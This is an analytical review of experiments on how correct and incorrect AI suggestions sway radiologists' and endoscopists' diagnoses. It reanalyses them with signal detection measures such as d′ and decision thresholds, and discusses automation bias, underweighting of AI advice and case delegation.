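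Only five radiologists were very experienced. Judging by the spread of their scores, the 95% confidence interval for their 45.5% average runs from about 34% to 57%. That uncertainty alone would put their d′ anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. The same calculation for the inexperienced radiologists gives 10% to 29%, so the two groups seem to differ. Dratsch and colleagues also report a significant difference between the groups when the AI suggested too high a category. In those cases, the average score for degree of bias was 4.0 among inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced.

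*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says the experiment has strong internal validity because it compares each radiologist's performance under right and wrong suggestions. But the review warns against applying the percentages to clinics, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The AI was also wrong 30% of the time in the main set, which gave any radiologist who noticed good reason to become stricter, while the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged the opposite. This one experiment can't show which influence was stronger, or what the same radiologists would do with a system that errs once in fifty cases.

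### Radiologists and other physicians with the same chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared physicians by specialty instead of years of experience. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight cases online, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and a proposed diagnosis with supporting findings. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong.

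Human experts had prepared all the advice. The investigators told some participants that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing on par with experts in the field. The participants rated the quality of the advice and then either agreed with the diagnosis or gave a different one.

The radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognizing wrong advice when they rated it. They rated it about 1.0 point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Yet wrong advice seemed to reduce both groups' accuracy about equally. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice for radiologists, and about 38 points lower for the other physicians. A natural interpretation is that the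 radiologists saw the problem and followed the advice anyway.

In signal detection terms, the 40- and 38-point differences show that both groups leaned towards accepting advice, but give little information about how well either group told right advice from wrong. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the participant agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice, so accuracy is H with right advice and 1 − F with wrong advice. The difference between them, H + F − 1, grows when a reviewer accepts more advice of both kinds. It would be zero for a reviewer with a neutral threshold, however poor their discernment.

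H and F can be calculated separately from the published figures. Among the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both. The rest accepted one of the two, so F was about .50. Adding the 40-point difference between H and F gives an H of about .90. The same calculation works for the other physicians, of whom 41.7% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 17.3% rejected both.

| Physicians | H | F | d′ | c |
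|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (138) | .90 | .50 | 1.3 | −0.65 |
| Internal and emergency medicine (127) | .75 | .62 | 0.4 | −0.50 |

The radiologists were much more discerning, accepting more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. This fits the quality ratings they gave. Their rates are close to those of the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel*. Calculating these values required fewer assumptions than in the mammography experiment, because participants had to say outright whether they agreed with each diagnosis. Participants got credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if their own alternative was also wrong, but that doesn't matter for measuring whether they accepted the AI's answer.

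Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical", and they conclude that individuals vary widely. Two wrong diagnoses per person are too few to support that conclusion. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting any wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by luck, close to the observed 27.5% and 28.3%. If the other physicians all had a 62% chance, about 39% would accept both and 14% would reject both, which is also not far from the observed results. Some radiologists may well be more gullible than others, but we can't identify them from this experiment.

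For the same reason, it isn't surprising that none of the personal characteristics in the study predicted who was susceptible, although radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall. The experiment had few veterans to compare with beginners, since 68% of the radiologists were between 25 and 34.

Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower if they believed it came from an AI, whereas the other physicians showed no significant difference. If this distrust had raised the radiologists' threshold for accepting advice, those told the advice came from an AI would have done worse when it was right and better when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues found no reliable sign of either. A survey in which experts say they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence that they will reject its answers.

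Some cases misled people far more than others. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was especially large in two cases involving areas that physicians are known to overlook, the region behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. Participants had only about 10 to 15 minutes for the whole study and took part for a chance in a raffle, so they may have looked less carefully than they would at a real patient's X-ray, which would reduce their discernment. Since everyone received advice on every case, this experiment had no unaided baseline either.

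### False alarms in scans for brain aneurysms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain that can burst, on 20 magnetic resonance scans. Three were residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI system and once without it as a baseline, at least four weeks apart.

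The study used real errors made by the AI software. Half of the scans contained at least one spot that the software had wrongly marked as an aneurysm, usually a loop in a vessel or a harmless widening where a vessel branches off. The other half contained only correct marks. Before the first session, the investigators showed the radiologists five correct marks to build their trust in the software. They also told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

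For each artery, the radiologists gave a rating from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and recommended no follow-up, another MRI, or X-ray angiography. The table shows their responses at the spots where the AI raised a false alarm. Each group made 30 judgments about these spots with the AI and 30 without it.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI → with AI | Recommended any follow-up, without AI → with AI |
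|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 → 7 | 10 → 22 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 11 → 12 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 11 → 9 |

The AI's false alarms strongly swayed the residents. The board-certified radiologists moved slightly in the same direction, though the change could easily be due to chance, and the neuroradiologists showed no shift towards the AI. Across all readers, most increases in suspicion were at arteries that the same person had confidently called normal without the AI.

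The neuroradiologists recommended follow-up for 9 of the 30 false alarms when they read with the AI, and for 11 of the same 30 when they read without it. Without the second figure as a baseline, the first would look like a 30% rate of over-reliance. These spots were hard to tell from aneurysms, and the software and the specialists tended to make similar mistakes. This may also explain some of the experienced radiologists' errors in the mammography experiment.

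The residents also gained the most from the AI. Their detection rate rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. For judging whether an aneurysm was present, these rates imply that their d′ rose from 1.4 to roughly 2.6, after the usual correction for a rate of 100%, and their c fell from +0.2 to about −0.9. The AI helped them tell diseased patients from healthy ones and also made them more willing to call an aneurysm. All three groups read faster with the AI, but it could add little else for the two more experienced groups, who already found nearly all of the aneurysms.

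Aneurysms are much rarer in practice than in these 20 scans. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence at 2% and cite performance figures for such software that imply false alarms in about 16% of scans. If the residents reacted to those false alarms as they did in the experiment, they would order unnecessary follow-up for about six or seven of every 100 people scanned, and they would find at most 0.6 additional aneurysms. That is about ten unnecessary follow-ups for each extra aneurysm found. In the experiment, all of the added follow-ups were MRI scans, not angiography. Many patients might accept that because a ruptured aneurysm is so dangerous.

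Each group had only three people, and 30 pairs of judgments are too few to rule out a modest effect on the neuroradiologists. Their behavior in a hospital may also differ from their ratings in a study. Two radiologists told the investigators that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up AI findings they doubted. A radiologist like this still has the discernment to recognize a false alarm, but follows it up because fear of a lawsuit has lowered their threshold for acting.

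### An Italian experiment with altered suggestions and heatmaps

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, first without AI, then with AI suggestions, and finally with AI suggestions and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the software. The sessions were at least a month apart. The investigators secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by just one BI-RADS-like category, so that the errors were believable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the details.

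For half of the altered suggestions (AI-first), radiologists saw the AI's answer before deciding, and the investigators counted how often they followed the wrong suggestion. For the other half (AI-second), radiologists decided first and could then revise their answer, and the investigators counted how often they abandoned a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. The table gives the results without heatmaps. The figures for the middle pair of radiologists follow from the totals.

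| Radiologists | Followed the AI when it came first | Switched to the AI after a correct first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience (2) | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium experience (2) | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High experience (2) | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six | 36.1% | 33.9% |

The right-hand column shows over-reliance in the strict sense, and may understate it. The percentages are shares of all altered cases, including any in which the radiologist's first answer was already wrong. Among cases with a correct first answer, the share in which the radiologist abandoned that answer must be at least as high.

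Experience seems to have helped, but the evidence is thin. Each percentage for a pair of radiologists is based on 60 decisions, and the most experienced pair followed the AI only seven fewer times than the least experienced pair. A gap of that size would not be surprising even if experience made no difference. Two radiologists are also too few to represent everyone at their level.

Adding heatmaps roughly halved both kinds of error. With heatmaps, radiologists followed 17.8% of the wrong suggestions when the AI came first, and switched away from a correct answer in 17.2% of cases when the AI came second. The least experienced pair improved the most in the AI-first cases, from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six of the altered cases. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following the AI in the AI-first cases were 0.56 times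 as high with heatmaps as without, a smaller effect than the odds ratio of 0.38 calculated from the raw counts.

Heatmaps could have reduced these errors by making radiologists more discerning or by making them stricter about every suggestion. Accuracy on the unaltered cases is some evidence against the second explanation. It was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps and 86.2% without AI, so the radiologists apparently still benefited from good suggestions. Comparing these results with AI alone on the same cases, or measuring the share of correct suggestions that radiologists accepted, would test this better.

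The study's design may have made heatmaps look more useful than they are. The radiologists always saw heatmaps in the last session, after they had read the same mammograms twice and gained practice with the AI. The investigators also created the errors by changing the suggested category. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it still reflected the software's original judgment and could have alerted radiologists to the error. When an AI actually misreads an image, its heatmap comes from the same misreading and may make the mistake more convincing.

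The interface in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could also show a heatmap, but the inexperienced radiologists still chose the wrong category for 80% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The experiment had no version without heatmaps, so they may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't solve the problem.

### How far the gradient with experience holds

The most experienced or specialized readers followed the fewest wrong suggestions in all four experiments. In the two experiments that allow an estimate of H, they also accepted at least as many right suggestions as the others. This pattern suggests better discernment, since a general distrust of AI would not produce it. The evidence is strongest for the difference between specialists and other physicians, where both groups are large. It is weaker for years of experience among radiologists, because the most experienced groups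 in the three experiments that compared them had only ten people in total.

The experiments disagree on whether experience can protect a radiologist completely. The neuroradiologists were not swayed by false alarms, but very experienced breast radiologists gave wrong ratings to more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The missing baseline could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. In the Italian experiment, the most experienced pair abandoned their own correct answer in 17 of 60 cases, which a missing baseline can't explain. The type of task may matter too. The neuroradiologists had to decide whether a marked spot was an aneurysm or a familiar lookalike, while the breast radiologists had to choose among neighboring categories of suspicion, where a wrong suggestion can seem nearly as reasonable as the right one.

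Most of the evidence for the gradient also comes from cases where the AI overstated what was on the image. Dratsch and colleagues found the clearest differences between groups when the AI suggested too high a category, and Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. A specialist can examine the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss it, but has no mark to examine when the AI misses something. Many radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they trusted that the software had been tuned to find nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might overlook. They may be too confident. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer.

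## How a wrong suggestion changes the search and the decision

A wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist in two ways. The radiologist may look less carefully because the AI has already given an answer, which weakens the evidence and lowers d′. Or the radiologist may look just as carefully but need less evidence to agree with the AI than to contradict it, which moves the threshold and leaves d′ unchanged.

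In the relevant experiments, readers judge whether a patient has a disease, so a higher c here means that the reader calls fewer patients back, whatever the AI suggested.

### One threshold for flagged cases and another for the rest

The usual account of how people work with a yes-or-no aid is the contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017, *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*). In this model, the aid classifies a case first, and the person then applies a lower threshold for calling disease if the aid flagged the case than if it did not.

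The best positions for the two thresholds follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI flags a share D of diseased cases (its detection rate) and leaves alone a share S of healthy ones (its specificity). If β₀ is the likelihood ratio at which the reader should start calling disease without any AI, then

β after a flag = β₀ × (1 − S) / D

β after no flag = β₀ × S / (1 − D)

Taking logarithms and subtracting the first from the second gives the ideal gap:

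gap in ln β = ln [D / (1 − D)] + ln [S / (1 − S)]

Since β₀ cancels, the gap depends only on the aid's accuracy and not, as Meyer and Kuchar point out, on the costs of errors or the reader's d′. The gap is zero for a worthless aid and infinite for a perfect one. Dividing the gap by the reader's d′ gives the distance between the two values of c, so a reader with a lower d′ should move the threshold further.

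In one example, an AI reads 90 scans, 45 with cancer and 45 without. It flags 41 of the cancers and 8 of the healthy scans. The gap is ln(41/4) + ln(37/8), or about 3.9. For a reader with a d′ of 2 who considers both kinds of error equally bad, the best c is −0.8 for flagged scans and +1.1 for the rest. The table shows how often this ideal reader would be wrong.

| Scans | Errors without AI | Errors with AI |
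|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flagged (41) | 16% | 3% |
| Cancers the AI missed (4) | 16% | 54% |
| Healthy scans the AI cleared (37) | 16% | 2% |
| Healthy scans the AI flagged (8) | 16% | 43% |

The reader's total errors fall from about 14 to about 8, compared with 12 for the AI alone. But the reader now overlooks more than half of the cancers the AI missed. Even ideal use of the AI increases a reader's errors on the cases the AI gets wrong, so such an increase doesn't prove that the reader trusts the AI too much.

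The calculation assumes that the reader and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Meyer and Kuchar note that the information available to the two will often overlap, in which case the AI can help less. The AI's suggestion then also deserves less weight.

As with rare targets, people usually move these thresholds too little. Bartlett and McCarley had 113 participants judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their thresholds averaged −0.54 after one verdict from the aid and +0.60 after the other, while the ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19. Participants did better with the aid than alone, but worse than if every decision had been left to either the participant or the aid, whichever was better at the task.

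Another explanation fit these results equally well. People may adopt the aid's answer on some trials regardless of how strong their own evidence is, whereas under the contingent-criterion model they should override the aid more often when their evidence is strong. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared the two accounts at two levels of difficulty and found that a mixture fit best. When people adopt the aid's answer outright, their own evidence has no effect on the decision, just as if they had not looked.

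A suggestion can also sway someone who has finished looking. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, people judged the tilt of striped patches, and a cue before or after the patches told them which tilt to expect. A simple model in which the cue moved only the decision threshold reproduced the effects of both early and late cues, and the threshold moved further when the cue came after the patches. Similarly, the radiologists in the Italian mammography experiment who gave up a correct first answer had already searched the image.

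### Chest X-rays wrongly marked normal or abnormal

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested six radiologists with a simulated AI that had the error rates in the example above. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read without AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were trying different AI programs, but the simulated AI gave each X-ray the same verdict, "normal" or "abnormal", every time.

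In two of these sessions, the investigators told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in one they said the results would not. In the last session, the results stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on each X-ray that the AI called abnormal. One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the analysis includes only the other five.

| Session | Missed cancers, when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False positives, when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
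|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A model with two thresholds predicts this pattern. If the radiologists had only become readier to order CT scans in general, they would have missed fewer cancers, but they missed more. The model also predicts fewer false positives on healthy X-rays that the AI correctly called normal. Bernstein and colleagues report in their supplement that these false positives fell from 22.7% without AI to 10.3% when the results stayed on file.

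If the evidence itself stayed the same, the z-scores of these rates show roughly how far the thresholds moved. After a verdict of "abnormal", the threshold fell by about 1.0 standard deviation. After "normal", it rose by about 0.5 as measured on the healthy X-rays and about 1.5 as measured on the cancers. The two thresholds were therefore between 1.6 and 2.5 standard deviations apart. The ideal distance for a reader with a d′ of 2 is 1.9, so the radiologists may have given the AI about as much weight as its accuracy deserved, unlike the people who judged colored dots.

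If only the threshold had moved, the healthy X-rays and the cancers should have shown the same shift. They didn't, which could mean that the radiologists also looked less carefully at X-rays that the AI called normal. On those X-rays, their d′ appears to have dropped from about 2.7 to 1.7. But the AI missed only four cancers, so there were only 20 readings of them per session, and the confidence interval for the unaided miss rate runs from 0.4% to 16%. If the true rate was 16%, d′ was already 1.7 without AI and didn't drop.

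The choice of cases matters too. Bernstein and colleagues say they picked cases that radiologists were likely to get right, so that a wrong verdict had room to do harm. That describes the four cancers but not the eight healthy X-rays that the AI wrongly flagged. Without any AI, the radiologists misjudged those eight about half the time and the other healthy X-rays less than a quarter of the time, so the false alarms were on X-rays that already looked suspicious.

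The radiologists agreed with a wrong "abnormal" verdict slightly more often when they thought the verdict would stay on file (86.0% against 80.5%, a difference of about two readings in 40). Bernstein and colleagues think that agreeing feels safer when a record would show the disagreement. In the model, keeping a record raises the penalty for missing a cancer that the AI flagged, because that looks worse in court than missing one that nobody flagged. The radiologist therefore has a reason to lower the threshold for flagged cases in particular. Meyer and Kuchar's result that penalties don't affect the gap doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an error carries the same penalty whatever the aid said.

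There is less evidence that the record affected cases the AI called normal. The difference in missed cancers could easily be due to chance, and the false-positive rate on healthy X-rays that the AI correctly cleared was about the same with or without the record.

In the session where the AI drew boxes, the radiologists missed fewer of the cancers on X-rays that it called normal. The AI drew boxes only on X-rays that it called abnormal, so the boxes can't have pointed to these cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the abnormal X-rays and left more attention for the rest, which would mean that the boxes improved the search. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement.

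### Ten screening readers who recalled fewer women with AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern. This is the experiment in which readers' detection rate fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI missed. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They read the mammograms without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions. The AI had found the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. It had marked something on 14 healthy mammograms and left the other 6 unmarked.

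On the 14 false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The table combines these cases with the 14 missed cancers. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published medians, with a recalled cancer counted as a hit and a recalled healthy woman as a false alarm.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women recalled | 79% | 61% |
| d′ | −0.25 | −0.56 |
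| c | −0.68 | 0.00 |

For example, c without AI is −½ [z(.71) + z(.79)] = −½ (0.55 + 0.81) = −0.68. With AI, the median reader recalled 5 or 6 of the 14 women with cancer, down from about 10, and 8 or 9 of the 14 healthy women, down from 11. Both d′ values are negative because the readers recalled a larger share of the healthy women. This is unsurprising, since these were cancers that an AI missed and healthy breasts that it flagged as suspicious. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians from different cases and leaves out the 32 mammograms that the AI judged correctly.

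The readers recalled fewer of the healthy women when they had AI, even though the AI had marked something on every one of those women's mammograms. If they had used one threshold for marked mammograms and another for unmarked ones, they should have recalled more. A general shift towards not recalling explains both changes better.

The scores on the marks may explain why the marks didn't alarm the readers. The software marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie shows a healthy mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman without AI, but only two did with it. Such low scores may have reassured readers who had suspected something worse. If low scores are more common among healthy women than among women with cancer, an ideal reader should raise the threshold on seeing one. The contingent-criterion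 model could then still be right if the threshold depends on the score as well as on whether there is a mark. Comparing how often readers dismissed low-scoring and high-scoring marks would test this.

The readers may also have become more relaxed because they saw the same 60 mammograms again. The radiologists in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also read with AI second and recalled far fewer women with it. Neither study had a comparison group that read twice without AI, so it is unclear how much of the shift comes from repetition.

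Choosing cases for the AI's failures also made its marks nearly useless as a guide to who had cancer. It marked something on 65% of the mammograms with cancer and 70% of those without. The formula for the ideal gap gives −0.2, so a reader who knew these rates would have ignored whether a mammogram had a mark. The readers couldn't know the rates, so a habit that works well with a better AI would have made them miss cancers here. The fall from 71% to 39% is therefore weak evidence of how many cancers such a habit causes readers to miss in ordinary screening.

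### What the eye tracking adds

For the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated (held their gaze on a spot) 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, or about 11 fixations instead of 12 over a 25-second reading. For the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the study's abstract reports them for the false alarms, as does Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

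Hall quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and missed lesions as a result. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, also writes that the eye tracking explains the mechanism and that the search "contracted". A 6% drop in fixations is limited support for this explanation, given that the readers lost nearly half of the cancers they had found on their own.

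However, an average over the whole mammogram could hide a larger change at one spot. It would help to know how often the readers' eyes landed on the cancer when they failed to recall a woman who had one. If their eyes rarely landed on it, the search failed, but if they looked at it for some time and still didn't recall her, the decision failed.

Even if readers clearly looked less, that would not show whether the threshold moved first or the search shortened first. A reader who needs less evidence to call a mammogram normal can stop looking sooner. Skimming also raises the computed c, because a reader who skims finds fewer cancers and fewer harmless lookalikes, and so recalls fewer women with cancer and fewer without it. The shift in c from −0.68 to 0 is consistent with either explanation.

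According to Hall, correct suggestions didn't change how the readers searched the mammograms. This is odd, because the readers couldn't know in advance which suggestions were correct. If people search less when there is no mark, they should do so whether or not there is a cancer. The study had only six healthy mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked, so it probably couldn't have detected a small change.

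Stronger evidence that AI redirects the search comes from a study of less unusual cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they told cancer from healthy tissue more accurately. Their average reading time didn't noticeably change. Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them read clearly normal cases faster. Looking less at the rest of the breast does little harm when the AI marks the cancer, but a cancer that the AI misses lies in the area that gets less attention.

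Reviewers can spend less time on a case and still have better evidence overall. The radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took an average of 13 seconds per exam with AI, down from 21 seconds, yet their d′ rose. The AI's information more than made up for whatever they lost by reading faster.

### AI misses and AI false alarms

Taib and colleagues advise the makers of screening AI to focus on avoiding missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. Hall also describes false alarms as comparatively low-risk. But the readers in that experiment still recalled 61% of the healthy women with false marks. They recalled even more without AI, but this doesn't show that they are good at dismissing false marks.

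Other experiments have found that false alarms do mislead people. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong verdicts of "abnormal" raised false positives by up to 35 percentage points, about as much as wrong verdicts of "normal" raised misses. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants made more false alarms when the software marked the wrong thing than when it marked nothing. In the aneurysm experiment, false marks misled the residents but not the neuroradiologists.

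The evidence that an AI's misses mislead people is more consistent. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that used computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks possible cancers. When the software failed to mark a cancer, people using it identified the cancer in 21% of readings, compared with 46% for a separate group working without it.

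Adjusting an AI to miss fewer cancers would also change how readers should respond to it. Suppose the makers of the AI in the 90-scan example adjust it to flag 98% of cancers instead of 91%, which lowers its specificity from 82% to 60% and leaves its d′ at about 2.3. A scan without a flag is now more likely to be healthy than before, but a flag is weaker evidence of cancer. The ideal reader with a d′ of 2 should therefore raise the thresholds for both flagged and unflagged scans. Of every 100 cancers, this reader would overlook one or two that the AI had also missed, down from five, but would dismiss seven that the AI had flagged, up from three. The reader and the AI together would miss slightly more cancers than before and recall more healthy people.

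Real readers may not dismiss correct flags so readily, and missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, so the advice to avoid misses could still be sound. But following it takes more time. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, and the researchers warn against changes that would add marks.

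## Experts who reject correct advice

Experts also override an AI when it is right. A high acceptance threshold or poor discernment can cause this. An experiment with 227 radiologists showed signs of both.

### An AI that beat most of the radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or with both. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

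Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI had an area under the ROC curve of .85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction reached .88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But on average they came no closer to the specialists' answer, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, brought them 4% closer to the specialists.

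The average includes gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but hurt them when it was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, and hurt those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who combined the information correctly would not do worse at any level of AI confidence, because they could disregard a prediction that added nothing.

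### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In log-odds, independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The model is

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + a × (log-odds without AI)

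The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares cases with and without the abnormality. Someone who updates correctly gives a weight of 1 to both this evidence and their own reading, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to that reading. (Agarwal and colleagues write d for the weight on the radiologist's own reading. It is unrelated to d′.) The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading.

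Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 10%, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The estimate should rise to 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to 20%. In the experiment, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one in three. So this radiologist would wrongly reject the AI's advice. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 should be enough to change the decision, but with these weights the ratio would have to be nearly 120.

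Underweighting acts like a raised acceptance threshold, making the radiologist less willing to give up their own answer for the AI's, whether the AI is right or wrong. In the model with separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged cases, these weights would put the two thresholds only 30% as far apart as they should be. For the people who judged colored dots, the figure was 48%. Underweighting wastes information, but on its own it can't make a radiologist worse than they would be without AI, because their beliefs still move in the right direction, though not far enough.

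The second mistake lowers discernment. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 50%, and the AI says 30%. If the AI usually gives a higher number for shadows like this one, its 30% is a reason to be less worried. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent would instead take it as further evidence of disease, because 30% is well above 10%, and with the estimated weights would go up to 59%.

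When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. Radiologists' answers got worse in those cases, and also in the 52% where the direction was right but the evidence seemed stronger than it was. Their answers improved in the remaining 25%, by enough to cancel the losses.

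How much radiologists underweight the AI is less certain than whether they do. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fit much better than the others, but they had not preregistered this comparison. In a version that fully accounts for the overlap, the weight on the AI is 0.53, twice as high but still far below the weight on the radiologist's own reading.

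### Why cases should go to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that an abnormality is absent, its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does even better and costs nothing. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, and do best without seeing its prediction.

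The number of cases that need a radiologist depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a reading costs $10 and a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If misses are very expensive, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without AI. These figures are for airspace opacity, a type of shadow in the lungs.

If training corrected the two mistakes, the conclusion would no longer hold, and showing radiologists the AI's prediction would be the best choice for many more cases. The radiologists got instructions, accuracy figures and fifty examples of the AI's output before the experiment, but months of finding out when the AI had been right might teach them more. A more accurate AI wouldn't be enough, because radiologists could still give its predictions too little weight or double-count what they had already seen. Delegation might also change how radiologists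 work, since those who know that the AI handles the easy cases will expect the rest to be difficult.

Perhaps some radiologists should have the AI even now, since 48% of them did better with it on average, but it is hard to know which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, though radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

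The result may not hold for other tasks either. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, an AI that looked for blood clots in the lungs made 43 errors and radiologists made 29 on the same scans, but the two together made only 7. Combining them cut false alarms from the AI's 36 to 5. One of the AI's mistakes was to take lymph nodes for a clot, an error a radiologist may easily recognize. A vague probability for a shadow the radiologist has already seen is harder to use.

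### Endoscopists who kept their wrong answers

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 doctors who examine the esophagus with a camera. The doctors watched videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each showed cancer or its precursors. The published counts cover 1,034 decisions that a doctor made first without AI and then with it.

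In 165 of these decisions (16%), the doctor ended up wrong although the AI was right. That is 19% of the decisions in which the AI was right. In 154 of the 165, the doctor had been wrong from the start rather than abandoning a correct answer.

Roser and colleagues report that experts were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The table, calculated from their counts with each judgment treated as a yes-or-no answer, gives little support for that.

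| | Non-experts (18) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |
| H | .81 | .81 |
| F | .63 | .67 |
| Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
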